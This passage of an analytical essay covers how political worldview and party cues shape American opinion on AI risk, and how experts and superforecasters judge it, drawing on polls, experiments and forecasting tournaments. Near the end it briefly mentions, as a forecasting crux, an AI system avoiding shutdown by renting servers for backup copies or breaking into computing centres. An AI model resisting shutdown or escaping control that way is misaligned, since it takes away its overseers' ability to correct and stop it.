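| Human activity is the main cause of climate change (Gallup, March 2026) | 90% | 28% | 62 | 40% |

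The first climate figures come from NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) and the second from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The figures differ partly because Pew also let people answer that they were not sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming.

Even where these AI gaps are widest, party explains only about 6% of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of how dangerous someone thinks AI is. It is a fairly good predictor of how dangerous they think climate change is. Expectations of catastrophe show the same contrast. In December 2025, 73% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans told YouGov that they would see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetime.

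The parties take opposite sides on climate policy but not on AI regulation. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about warming, and that the gap had been at least 51 points in the ten years Pew had asked the question.

But climate change was not always so divisive. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming. That 20-point gap, with a majority of each party on the same side, is close to the gaps over AI regulation in 2026. The climate gap then tripled over 25 years, as Democrats became more convinced and Republicans less. One precedent cannot show that AI will follow the same path, especially since people may see AI's effects on their jobs sooner than they could see those of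 warming.

All these figures are American, and voters elsewhere may not divide the same way. In their German experiments, Hemesath and Tepe found the left and right about equally biased, but this doesn't show which side worries more about AI.

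## Do opinions on AI risk follow worldview or party?

There are two main explanations for why American Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on AI between 2021 and 2026. According to Kahan's worldview account, people judge AI by whether it suits the kind of society they want. According to the party account, leaders take a position and many of their supporters adopt it. Political scientists use the term *party cue* for a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. The same poll often fits both accounts because egalitarian communitarians tend to vote Democratic and hierarchical individualists tend to vote Republican.

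### What each account predicts

People whose values conflict with their party are the most informative. Suppose that Owen, the communitarian who organises warehouse workers, is an American who votes Republican because of his church. If worldview drives opinion, he should see AI much as communitarian Democrats do. If party cues drive it, he should see AI as other Republicans do, whatever their values.

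The accounts also differ on how fast opinions should change. Under the worldview account, opinions of AI should change slowly because people's general preferences about how to order society do. The party account predicts a shift soon after leaders take opposing sides, possibly within weeks, and the largest shift among loyal supporters who follow politics closely enough to know what their leaders have said. It makes no prediction before leaders take sides, because supporters have no position to copy.

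### Five years of polls

The speed of the change favors the party explanation, since Americans' basic values surely did not reverse in the five years it took the parties to switch positions. The timing fits too. The gap changed most between 2024 and 2025, when Trump returned to office and Pew Research Center found no gap between the parties. Members of Congress are also divided by party. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, which draws on their public statements and bills, found that Democrats mostly want more safeguards and Republicans mostly want the government to leave the industry alone.

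But party cues cannot explain how the gap began, because Republicans were already warier of AI in 2021, before the parties had clear positions on it. Values may explain this better, since Castelo and Ward found that conservatives were slightly less favourable towards AI, and egalitarians in O'Shaughnessy's study were unexpectedly favourable towards it.

Opinions about jobs are harder for the party account to explain. Republicans' expectations about jobs barely changed between 2024 and 2026, while Democrats became much gloomier. If Republicans were following Trump, who has promoted AI, they should have become less worried about losing work to it. Trump may have caused the Democrats' change, because people also take cues from what their opponents support. In two experiments with an invented trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) found that people supported the agreement significantly less when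 they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

Data centres are a useful test because Trump has loudly defended them. At the end of August 2026 he wrote that their opponents want to be "backwards and poor" (Mitchell, 2026, *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*). Yet between January and July, the share of his own voters who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home had already risen from 26% to 33%, while among Kamala Harris's voters it rose from 33% to 53% (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*). Trump's support may have slowed the change among Republicans, or they may care less about the climate. They were also getting mixed signals, since the Republican candidates Ken Paxton and Mike Rogers kept their distance from data centres.

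Comparing party averages also cannot rule out that the gap may have moved because people switched parties, without anyone changing their mind. If 50 of every 100 Republicans were worried about AI, and ten of them left the party while ten unworried people joined, the share of worried Republicans would fall from 50% to 40%.

### What AI has come to stand for

The polls may still fit the worldview account, because people with stable values can form new opinions of AI when they come to associate it with different things. By 2026 an American who heard the word "AI" might think of layoffs, a few enormously rich companies and a race with China rather than the spam filters in O'Shaughnessy's survey. An egalitarian who once hoped that AI would make decisions fairer could now expect it to enrich its owners at everyone else's expense. A hierarchical individualist who once distrusted AI as an untested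 novelty could now see it as a successful industry and a source of national strength.

Changes in public opinion of the companies support this. In the Harris poll reported by Axios, Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, said big technology companies had seemed progressive for a decade, but AI firms other than Anthropic had since shifted to the right.

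The worldview account does not easily explain that exception. Anthropic is also a large AI company whose leader predicts heavy job losses, but the gap in its reputation was only 1 point. It had quarrelled with the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons. Republicans may have rated it lower for opposing their president. But a defender of the worldview account could answer that Democrats liked the refusal itself.

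This flexibility is a weakness, as it was with the HPV vaccine, because it lets researchers explain any result afterwards. They could avoid this by asking people what AI brings to mind before asking how dangerous it is, but they would still have to explain why the meaning of AI changed. The White House has mostly presented AI as a contest with China. If Republicans think of China because Trump talks about it, then they are applying their values to a picture of AI that their party gave them, and the worldview and party accounts are both partly right.

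### Four beliefs about AI and work

A November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians is the closest thing to a record of what AI meant to people before the parties switched positions on AI. In the survey, reported in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked who would gain and who would lose from AI, including whether it would help workers or replace them and what it would do to wages and prices. They then used *latent class analysis*, a statistical method for finding groups of people who give similar patterns of answers.

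*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four types of people: Complementers, who expect AI to make workers more capable; Substituters, who expect it to replace them; Skeptics, who doubt it will have the promised effects; and Uncertains. Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy AI regulation and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

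Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divide voters along existing party lines and that politicians could easily make use of them. The alignment they found in 2023 may not have survived, because Republicans were then the more concerned party and that has since reversed. Politicians of either party could try to win over the Substituters, whose preferences cross party lines. Limiting immigration is mainly a Republican cause in the United States, while taxing companies that automate would appeal more to the left.

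A single survey cannot show whether beliefs about AI affect votes or parties affect those beliefs. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, suggests that voters tend to adopt their leaders' view of a new technology. That may be true, but showing it would take a different kind of study.

### Republicans who disagree with Trump

Trump's voters don't appear to simply follow him on AI regulation. In a May 2026 Politico poll, only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted it to set strict rules or at least broad principles.

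| View | MAGA Trump voters | Other Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| The administration has done enough to make the US lead in AI | 55% | 43% |
| Safe, well-regulated AI matters more, even if China develops faster | 42% | 54% |

The party account predicts this pattern, because the people most attached to Trump are closest to his position. But even they are not very close to it, since on the question about China, as many MAGA voters put safety first as wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. Attachment to Trump may also go with particular values, such as a stronger preference for hierarchy, and the poll did not measure those values.

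Republican leaders disagree too. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida tried to pass an AI "bill of rights" and opposes Trump's attempts at *preemption*, the use of federal law to stop states from making their own rules. The White House opposed an AI safety bill that a Republican introduced in Utah. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee blocked fellow Republican Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A Republican voter who supports regulation may therefore be following a Republican leader other than the president.

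The Institute for Family Studies has also tested what voters make of these disputes. It publicly opposes preemption, so it had a stake in the result, though it says it tried to word its questions neutrally. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan. Participants read statements by well-known people without being told who had made them. Sixty percent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI developers must cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man," and 35% with a call by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, to cut red tape and help American companies win.

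Because the names were hidden, the institute tested the effect of the messages rather than of party cues. To measure a cue, it would have had to show the same statement with and without its author's name. It is also unsurprising that more people agree with moral discernment than with deregulation.

Toscano and Stone came closer in a second test. They told each participant about one position that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district might take, choosing the party and position at random, and asked whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporters of both parties said they would be more likely to vote for candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral on preemption nationally but more negative in the six states, and those in Michigan and Louisiana were especially willing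 to turn against a candidate who supported it.

Many Republicans, then, did not share President Trump's position on preemption. But the question did not identify the position as his, and some may not have known. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. The result shows that Republican voters had their own views about AI policy, but it does not show how many would have kept them after hearing from Trump.

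### How strong are party cues?

Experiments on other subjects suggest that some people would change their opinions on AI risk to follow a party leader. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Both statements were true because Trump had taken both sides of the same issue. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who called themselves conservatives were among the most likely to follow him in either direction.

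This is another reason to doubt that party mattered as little to views on AI regulation as Eichen and colleagues found after adjusting for ideology. If many self-described conservatives will support a liberal policy because Trump does, calling oneself conservative is partly a sign of loyalty, and adjusting for ideology may hide some of the effect of party.

People who knew little about politics were also especially likely to follow Trump in Barber and Pope's experiment. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction about attentive partisans, because a person has to hear a cue before accepting it, and the experiment ensured that everyone heard it. In ordinary life, people who ignore politics may be the most willing to follow a leader but also the least likely to know what the leader thinks about AI.

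The polls on AI could reflect an early stage of this process. Pew found large shifts among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans but little change among moderates in either party. If those two groups pay more attention to politics, they would have heard the cues first. But they probably also have the strongest values, so a change in what AI stands for would affect them most.

Arguments and evidence can still persuade people whose party leader takes the other side. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this with 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). Participants could see arguments and evidence for one side, a statement that Trump or Joe Biden took the other side, or both. The leader's position often had more influence than the arguments. But the arguments were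 about as persuasive when people knew their own leader disagreed as when they weren't told the leader's position. People seem to have treated that position as one more piece of information.

If that holds for AI, a Republican who hears Trump praise the technology may become less worried about losing control of it, but a good safety study should still raise that person's worry by about as much as it would have before. Republicans and Democrats could then disagree about the danger even though both were learning from the evidence.

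Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people learn where Trump or a leading Democrat stands on AI and then say how dangerous they think it is. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the closest equivalent in late 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement. The researchers presented each statement as fictitious so that nobody would mistake it for a real leader's speech.

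The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People responded more to the statement that contradicted their initial opinion of the technology, so the statements brought opinions closer together. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced arguments moved opinions further apart.

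Some of this convergence may have occurred only because people who were already very pessimistic had little room to become more so. Still, it shows that political talk about AI did not have to polarise people in 2024. Polarisation may have required parties to take up the issue. Battiston and colleagues point out that parties in Europe and the United States had said little about AI, and suggest that they saw little to gain from an issue that did not divide voters.

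### How a neutral issue acquires a side

Two vaccines show how easily this can go differently. Hepatitis B and HPV are both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to the standard list for children, and most parents first heard of it from a doctor they trusted. In 2007 and 2008, when states were fighting over the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine. The maker of the HPV vaccine, hoping to get ahead of a competitor, had campaigned for state legislatures to require it for schoolgirls. Parents learned about it from political news, in which commentators accused one another of valuing virginity above life or using girls as laboratory rats.

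Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, think that such accusations turn a danger into a test of loyalty. Their "antagonistic memes" are catchy arguments that tie a position on a risk to contempt for another group. This would explain why people fight over so few dangers when they could fight over many more.

They tested the idea in the spring of 2016 on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects if a woman catches it while pregnant. Americans were not yet divided over it. Each of 2,400 US adults read one of three news stories, all giving the same facts about the virus and the same official advice. One was a plain public health story. Another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread Zika, and the third with an anti-immigration group's warning that illegal immigrants could spread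 it. Participants then rated the risk to Americans' health and how worried they were that the virus would reach their area.

The researchers combined the two answers into a scale on which zero is about average and one unit is a standard deviation.

| Story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | More concerned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | −0.20 | 0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.45 |
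| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.74 |
| Immigration | 0.16 | −0.05 | Hierarchical individualists, by 0.21 |

The global warming story widened the gap only because hierarchical individualists became less concerned. The immigration story reversed the gap. Neither people's values nor the medical facts had changed, so this is a small-scale version of what happened with AI, according to the worldview account.

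The stories also affected what people believed. Participants judged several false statements, including one that Europe was having a Zika outbreak. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were more likely to accept such statements when fear of Zika suited their side, and this effect was larger among those who understood science well. On the European outbreak, the difference was 27 percentage points for people one standard deviation above average in science comprehension, compared with about 4 points, which could be chance, for people of average comprehension. This supports motivated System 2 reasoning better than most later experiments do, but a replication would be useful because attempts to replicate the gun-ban puzzle failed.

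Prior beliefs explain some of these results. A person who doubts global warming has a legitimate reason to ignore a warning that it will spread a virus. This doubt does not explain why hierarchical individualists were less worried after this story than after the plain one, but they may have distrusted the whole article because it relied on an environmental group. The stories did not affect support for policies against Zika, although Kahan and colleagues' theory predicted an effect. Nearly everyone already supported those policies, so there was little room for support to change.

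The experiment does not show whether opinions follow worldview or party. Global warming and immigration are also party issues, so readers can tell from a headline about either which party is likely to agree with it. Kahan and colleagues grouped people by worldview, but grouping them by party would have put many of the same people together.

Legislators can similarly connect a new issue to an existing dispute. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied American state laws on AI from 2019 to 2022 and identified four "partisan triggers". Legislators may divide over what the problem is, which policy tool to use, or who is asking for the law, or they may divide because the issue falls within a policy area where the parties already disagree.

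Their example from Idaho involved all four. Some courts use software to estimate whether it is safe to release a defendant before trial. In 2019 a Republican legislator named Chaney proposed a bill, HB 118, requiring such software to be free of bias and open to public inspection. Supporters warned of racial bias. One opponent denied that this bias existed, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers said the real unfairness was making defendants pay for bail.

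Chaney and his allies then talked less about race and more about secrecy, arguing that the public should be able to see how the software worked, whatever people thought about bias. Legislators dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased, which had also looked hard to implement. Companies that insure bail were a powerful ally of the bill, because they would lose customers if courts released more people without bail. Supporters also presented the software as an example of the government's use of AI, not only as a criminal justice issue. A civil liberties group described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended version unanimously.

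Two years later in Colorado, a bill on insurers' use of AI kept its focus on racial discrimination. Insurance associations opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote.

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer oversight. The parties also disagreed about AI in policing, which was already a disputed subject. About half of the Democrats (51%) thought that the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of the Republicans.

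Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they may have missed the worst partisan fights. But voters showed a similar pattern in 2026, when they were further apart on whether AI increases inequality than on whether it could cause extinction. Neither party has spent decades arguing about machines that escape human control. The issue could become more partisan if the main remedy proposed is a large new regulator.

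These findings suggest that both accounts may apply, at different stages. First, someone links AI to an existing dispute, such as climate change or the power of large companies. Politicians then extend their position in that dispute to AI, and their supporters learn from them which view of AI goes with their party. Voters' values may affect which links catch on, but once the parties have taken sides, people can follow their party without thinking about values.

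### A study that could separate the two accounts

To separate the accounts, researchers would need a *panel* (a survey repeated with the same people) that measures both worldview and party. Suppose half the people in each of four groups worry about losing control of AI. Over the next two years, Democratic leaders warn about this risk and Republican leaders dismiss it, while AI becomes more closely associated with rich companies. The figures below are invented.

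| Group | Worried at the start | Worried later, if people follow party | Worried later, if people follow worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Democrats | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Hierarchical Democrats | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Egalitarian Republicans | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Hierarchical Republicans | 50% | 40% | 40% |

An ordinary poll would not show which account was right, because the results would look like a party divide either way. If four-fifths of Democrats are egalitarian and four-fifths of Republicans are hierarchical, 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would be worried under the first account, and 56% and 44% under the second. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to look separately at hierarchical Democrats and egalitarian Republicans, who move in opposite directions under the two accounts.

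Researchers would need to record people's values and party at the start, because people may later adjust either to fit the other. They should also ask what AI brings to mind and where people think each party stands, since someone who does not know Trump's position cannot be following it. The order of later changes would then help distinguish the two accounts. If Trump turned against AI and Republicans became alarmed within weeks, while their values and their picture of AI stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for the party account. If people's picture of AI changed first, and this changed the opinions of egalitarians in both parties, the worldview account would be more plausible.

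Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project by Magistro that will survey 2,000 Americans four times over 18 months. It will compare how beliefs about AI and work change in different partisan groups, a comparison that no existing dataset allows. But the plan does not mention cultural worldview, and the surveys can show who changed their mind only if the same people answer each time.

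A panel of 2,000 would also be rather small. If 900 people leaned towards each party and a fifth of each group had the less usual values, there would be only 180 hierarchical Democrats and 180 egalitarian Republicans. In a single wave, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points between them. The researchers could also test the effect of cues directly by telling a random half of the panel where the party leaders stand. People whose values and party conflict may be unusual in other ways too. If many of them care little about politics, they may be slow to respond to a leader's cue or to a change in what AI stands for.

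## Do experts judge evidence on AI risk more impartially?

Experts have read the evidence on AI risk that most people take on trust. But their salaries, reputations and friendships can depend on what they conclude from it, and each side of the argument accuses the other of motivated reasoning.

### Who gains from which belief?

According to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suggested in 2016 that AI developers may be more likely to believe AI is good for society because the belief helps their careers. A developer who decided the work was dangerous might have to give up a good salary and the respect of colleagues.

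The same accusation applies to people who work on AI safety. Someone who has spent ten years on the subject may have a job, a circle of friends and a reputation that all depend on the danger being real. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about the large 2023 survey that asked AI researchers to estimate the chance of human extinction. They point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and they advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake.

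A motive shows only that a person could be biased, and it is often unclear in which direction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10–25% while their companies continue to build AI. If financial interest led people to deny the danger, these three should be among the first to do so. But it could also lead them to exaggerate the danger, because such warnings advertise how powerful their AI is. A motive that can explain both a high estimate and a low one isn't much use as an explanation.

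A double standard would be better evidence for either charge. To look for one, researchers could ask developers and safety researchers to rate a test of an AI model's honesty, and vary the result they are told, as Kahan did with his test of open-mindedness. Because of the identification problem, they would also have to record each person's expectations beforehand. Researchers could also follow people who change jobs. If a researcher's estimate of the danger fell after they joined an AI company, while the estimates of similar researchers who stayed at universities did not change, that would support Baum.

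No published study appears to have done either with AI experts. The existing studies are mostly surveys, which can show whether experts are most optimistic where their profession has the most to gain.

### Graduate students and recommendation systems

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tried this with 425 students who were finishing a graduate AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most worked in computing or had done so recently, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI, so they are not an ideal group for testing a theory about AI developers.

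On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. The gap was 1.29 points for self-driving cars and 0.76 for automating work, as we would expect from Baum's argument, since both could make the industry a lot of money. But the students rated AI that recommends news and products 0.16 points lower than the public did, even though AI experts as a profession have a large commercial interest in it.

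The researchers call this mixed evidence, partly because of that exception and partly because the students differed from the public in almost every other way. They were younger, richer and better educated, and 81% of them were men, compared with 49% of the public sample. Members of the public with any of these traits tended to have a better opinion of AI, so the students might have liked AI whatever their occupation.

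The students' values do less to explain the gap. The students were less sceptical of technology and more egalitarian than the public, which should have made them more supportive of AI. But they were also less individualist and less averse to risk, and in the public sample those traits were associated with less support. The student sample was too small for the researchers' full model, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for all these differences.

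The exception is not strong evidence against Baum either. A student who writes software for a bank gains nothing from recommendation systems and may know more about their faults. A more informative study would compare people who build recommendation systems with people who build self-driving cars to see whether each group thinks better of its own product.

### Experts see more benefit, but not always less risk

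Larger surveys have also found experts more optimistic than the public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and US adults in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world that summer and compared their answers with those from a 2023 survey of the British public.

| Opinion | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me rather than harm me | 76% | 24% | McClain and colleagues |
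| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

The first row is not necessarily a sign of bias, because people who can build AI systems will probably gain more from them than call centre workers will.

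Experts and the public are much closer on some of the harms. The researchers O'Donovan surveyed and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed 2,199 US-based scientists who had published on AI and compared their answers with those of a public sample from 2020. On a seven-point scale, the scientists rated AI as much more likely to improve people's health than the public did (5.3 against 4.0). But the two groups gave similar ratings to the chance that AI would give some people too much power (5.2 against 5.1) or threaten personal liberties (4.6 in both). Any professional interest the scientists have in AI has not stopped them from recognizing these dangers.

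Not every survey agrees. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a development overall, which is a difference in values rather than in how they assessed evidence.

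O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human direction. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

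This reads too much into the answers, because respondents could name only one greatest worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, and still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. In O'Donovan's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, although the survey didn't define the term. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% against 10%). Researchers' fears seem to depend a good deal on what they think AI will become.

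### Industry and university researchers

Industry and university researchers both know the subject, so comparing them tests Baum's argument better than comparing experts with the public. In O'Donovan's survey, industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as Baum would expect. About 2% of university researchers named environmental damage as their main worry, and almost no industry researchers did.

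Other answers don't fit the argument well. AI companies save a lot of money if they can train models on other people's work without asking. Yet 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, nearly the same as the 47% of academics. Industry researchers were also slightly more likely than academics to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%).

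*Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the first results from a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts. It found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Most of these groups don't earn their living by building AI, so a shared professional motive is unlikely to explain why their forecasts are alike. But a developer could be objective about how fast AI will improve and still play down the harm it might do.

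Scientists also have political values, and Bao found that more conservative AI scientists saw slightly less risk in AI and slightly more benefit. This is the opposite of what Castelo and Ward had found among the public, but it resembles the political divide among American voters in 2026. The choice of questions may partly explain this pattern. The risks covered were inequality, concentrated power, lost liberties and lost jobs, but not extinction. Two of the four benefits were national security and fighting terrorism. Including risks such as moral decline or dependence on China might have changed the result.

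Scientists who agreed that "scientists know best what is good for the public" also saw less risk and more benefit, which may hint at professional self-regard. But all these links were weak, with standardised effects of about 0.1, and most AI scientists did not see AI as simply risky or simply beneficial. The largest group, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits.

### Months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long discussion would bring experts closer together on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in these dangers, and the others were superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The participants had four months and an incentive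 to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much, so unfamiliarity with one another's arguments was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version in 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about it. For eight weeks they read, debated online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but AI systems make all the important decisions.

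| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even these small changes were partly due to events outside the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

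The institute found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which suggests that neither was closed-minded. The sceptics were also less stubborn than the table suggests. Measured in odds, their median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so the two changes were of similar size.

As with Marta and Owen, the groups could have given the evidence the same weight even if their estimates changed by very different amounts. A report that tripled everyone's odds would have raised the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 50%, but the sceptics' only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

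The groups started from different general expectations. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. This group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The institute calls these differences of worldview, but they concern how the world works, not how society should be ordered, so they are not cultural worldviews in Kahan's sense.

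The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery all counted as severe effects. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for 2100 worryingly high. One wrote that the same policies were needed whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing.

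The project also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI system had certain dangerous abilities, including the ability to avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The gap might narrow even less, because the two sides might not agree that the event had happened. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that avoiding shutdown could mean renting servers for backup copies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

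One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, which would fit identity-protective cognition. The institute thinks it more likely that people would infer surprising new evidence if someone whose reasoning they trust changed their mind. That inference would be sensible, but it would still keep groups divided if each trusts mainly its own members. The concerned participants and the sceptics each learned that 11 thoughtful people disagreed with them about whether the danger was serious or remote, but neither group treated this as a strong reason to change its view.

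The study had only 22 participants, so it can't show how experts in general respond to argument. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. It found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on AI risk. People with unusually firm views are harder to persuade on any subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

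### Checking the forecasts

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known, though it is still too early to check forecasts for 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the predictions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that later occurred, three of which were scores on standard tests of AI models.

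| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists had considered each result two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should therefore now trust the specialists more on the speed of AI progress. But the same general advance in AI produced all four results in the table, so they should not be treated as four separate pieces of evidence.

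On climate technology, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The specialists had also expected faster change in AI, where their forecasts were more accurate. This looks like the same difference in starting assumptions that divided the two groups in the smaller study, and it is hard to attribute to anyone's stake in AI.

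Across all the questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100, so neither concerned experts nor sceptics can fairly claim that the better forecasters share their view.

Later forecasts of AI progress were closer to the truth. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters still underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, predicting 62% when it was 82%. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, which makes the task easier.

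Experts and superforecasters also seem to disagree less about AI progress than they did. The institute's newer panel found few differences between them in 2025, although the experts expected more progress where they did differ. In its 2026 survey on major risks, the superforecasters thought a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050 was somewhat more likely than the experts did. The people and the questions had changed since 2022, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But these results would be strange if superforecasters had a fixed commitment to playing down AI risk.

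### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

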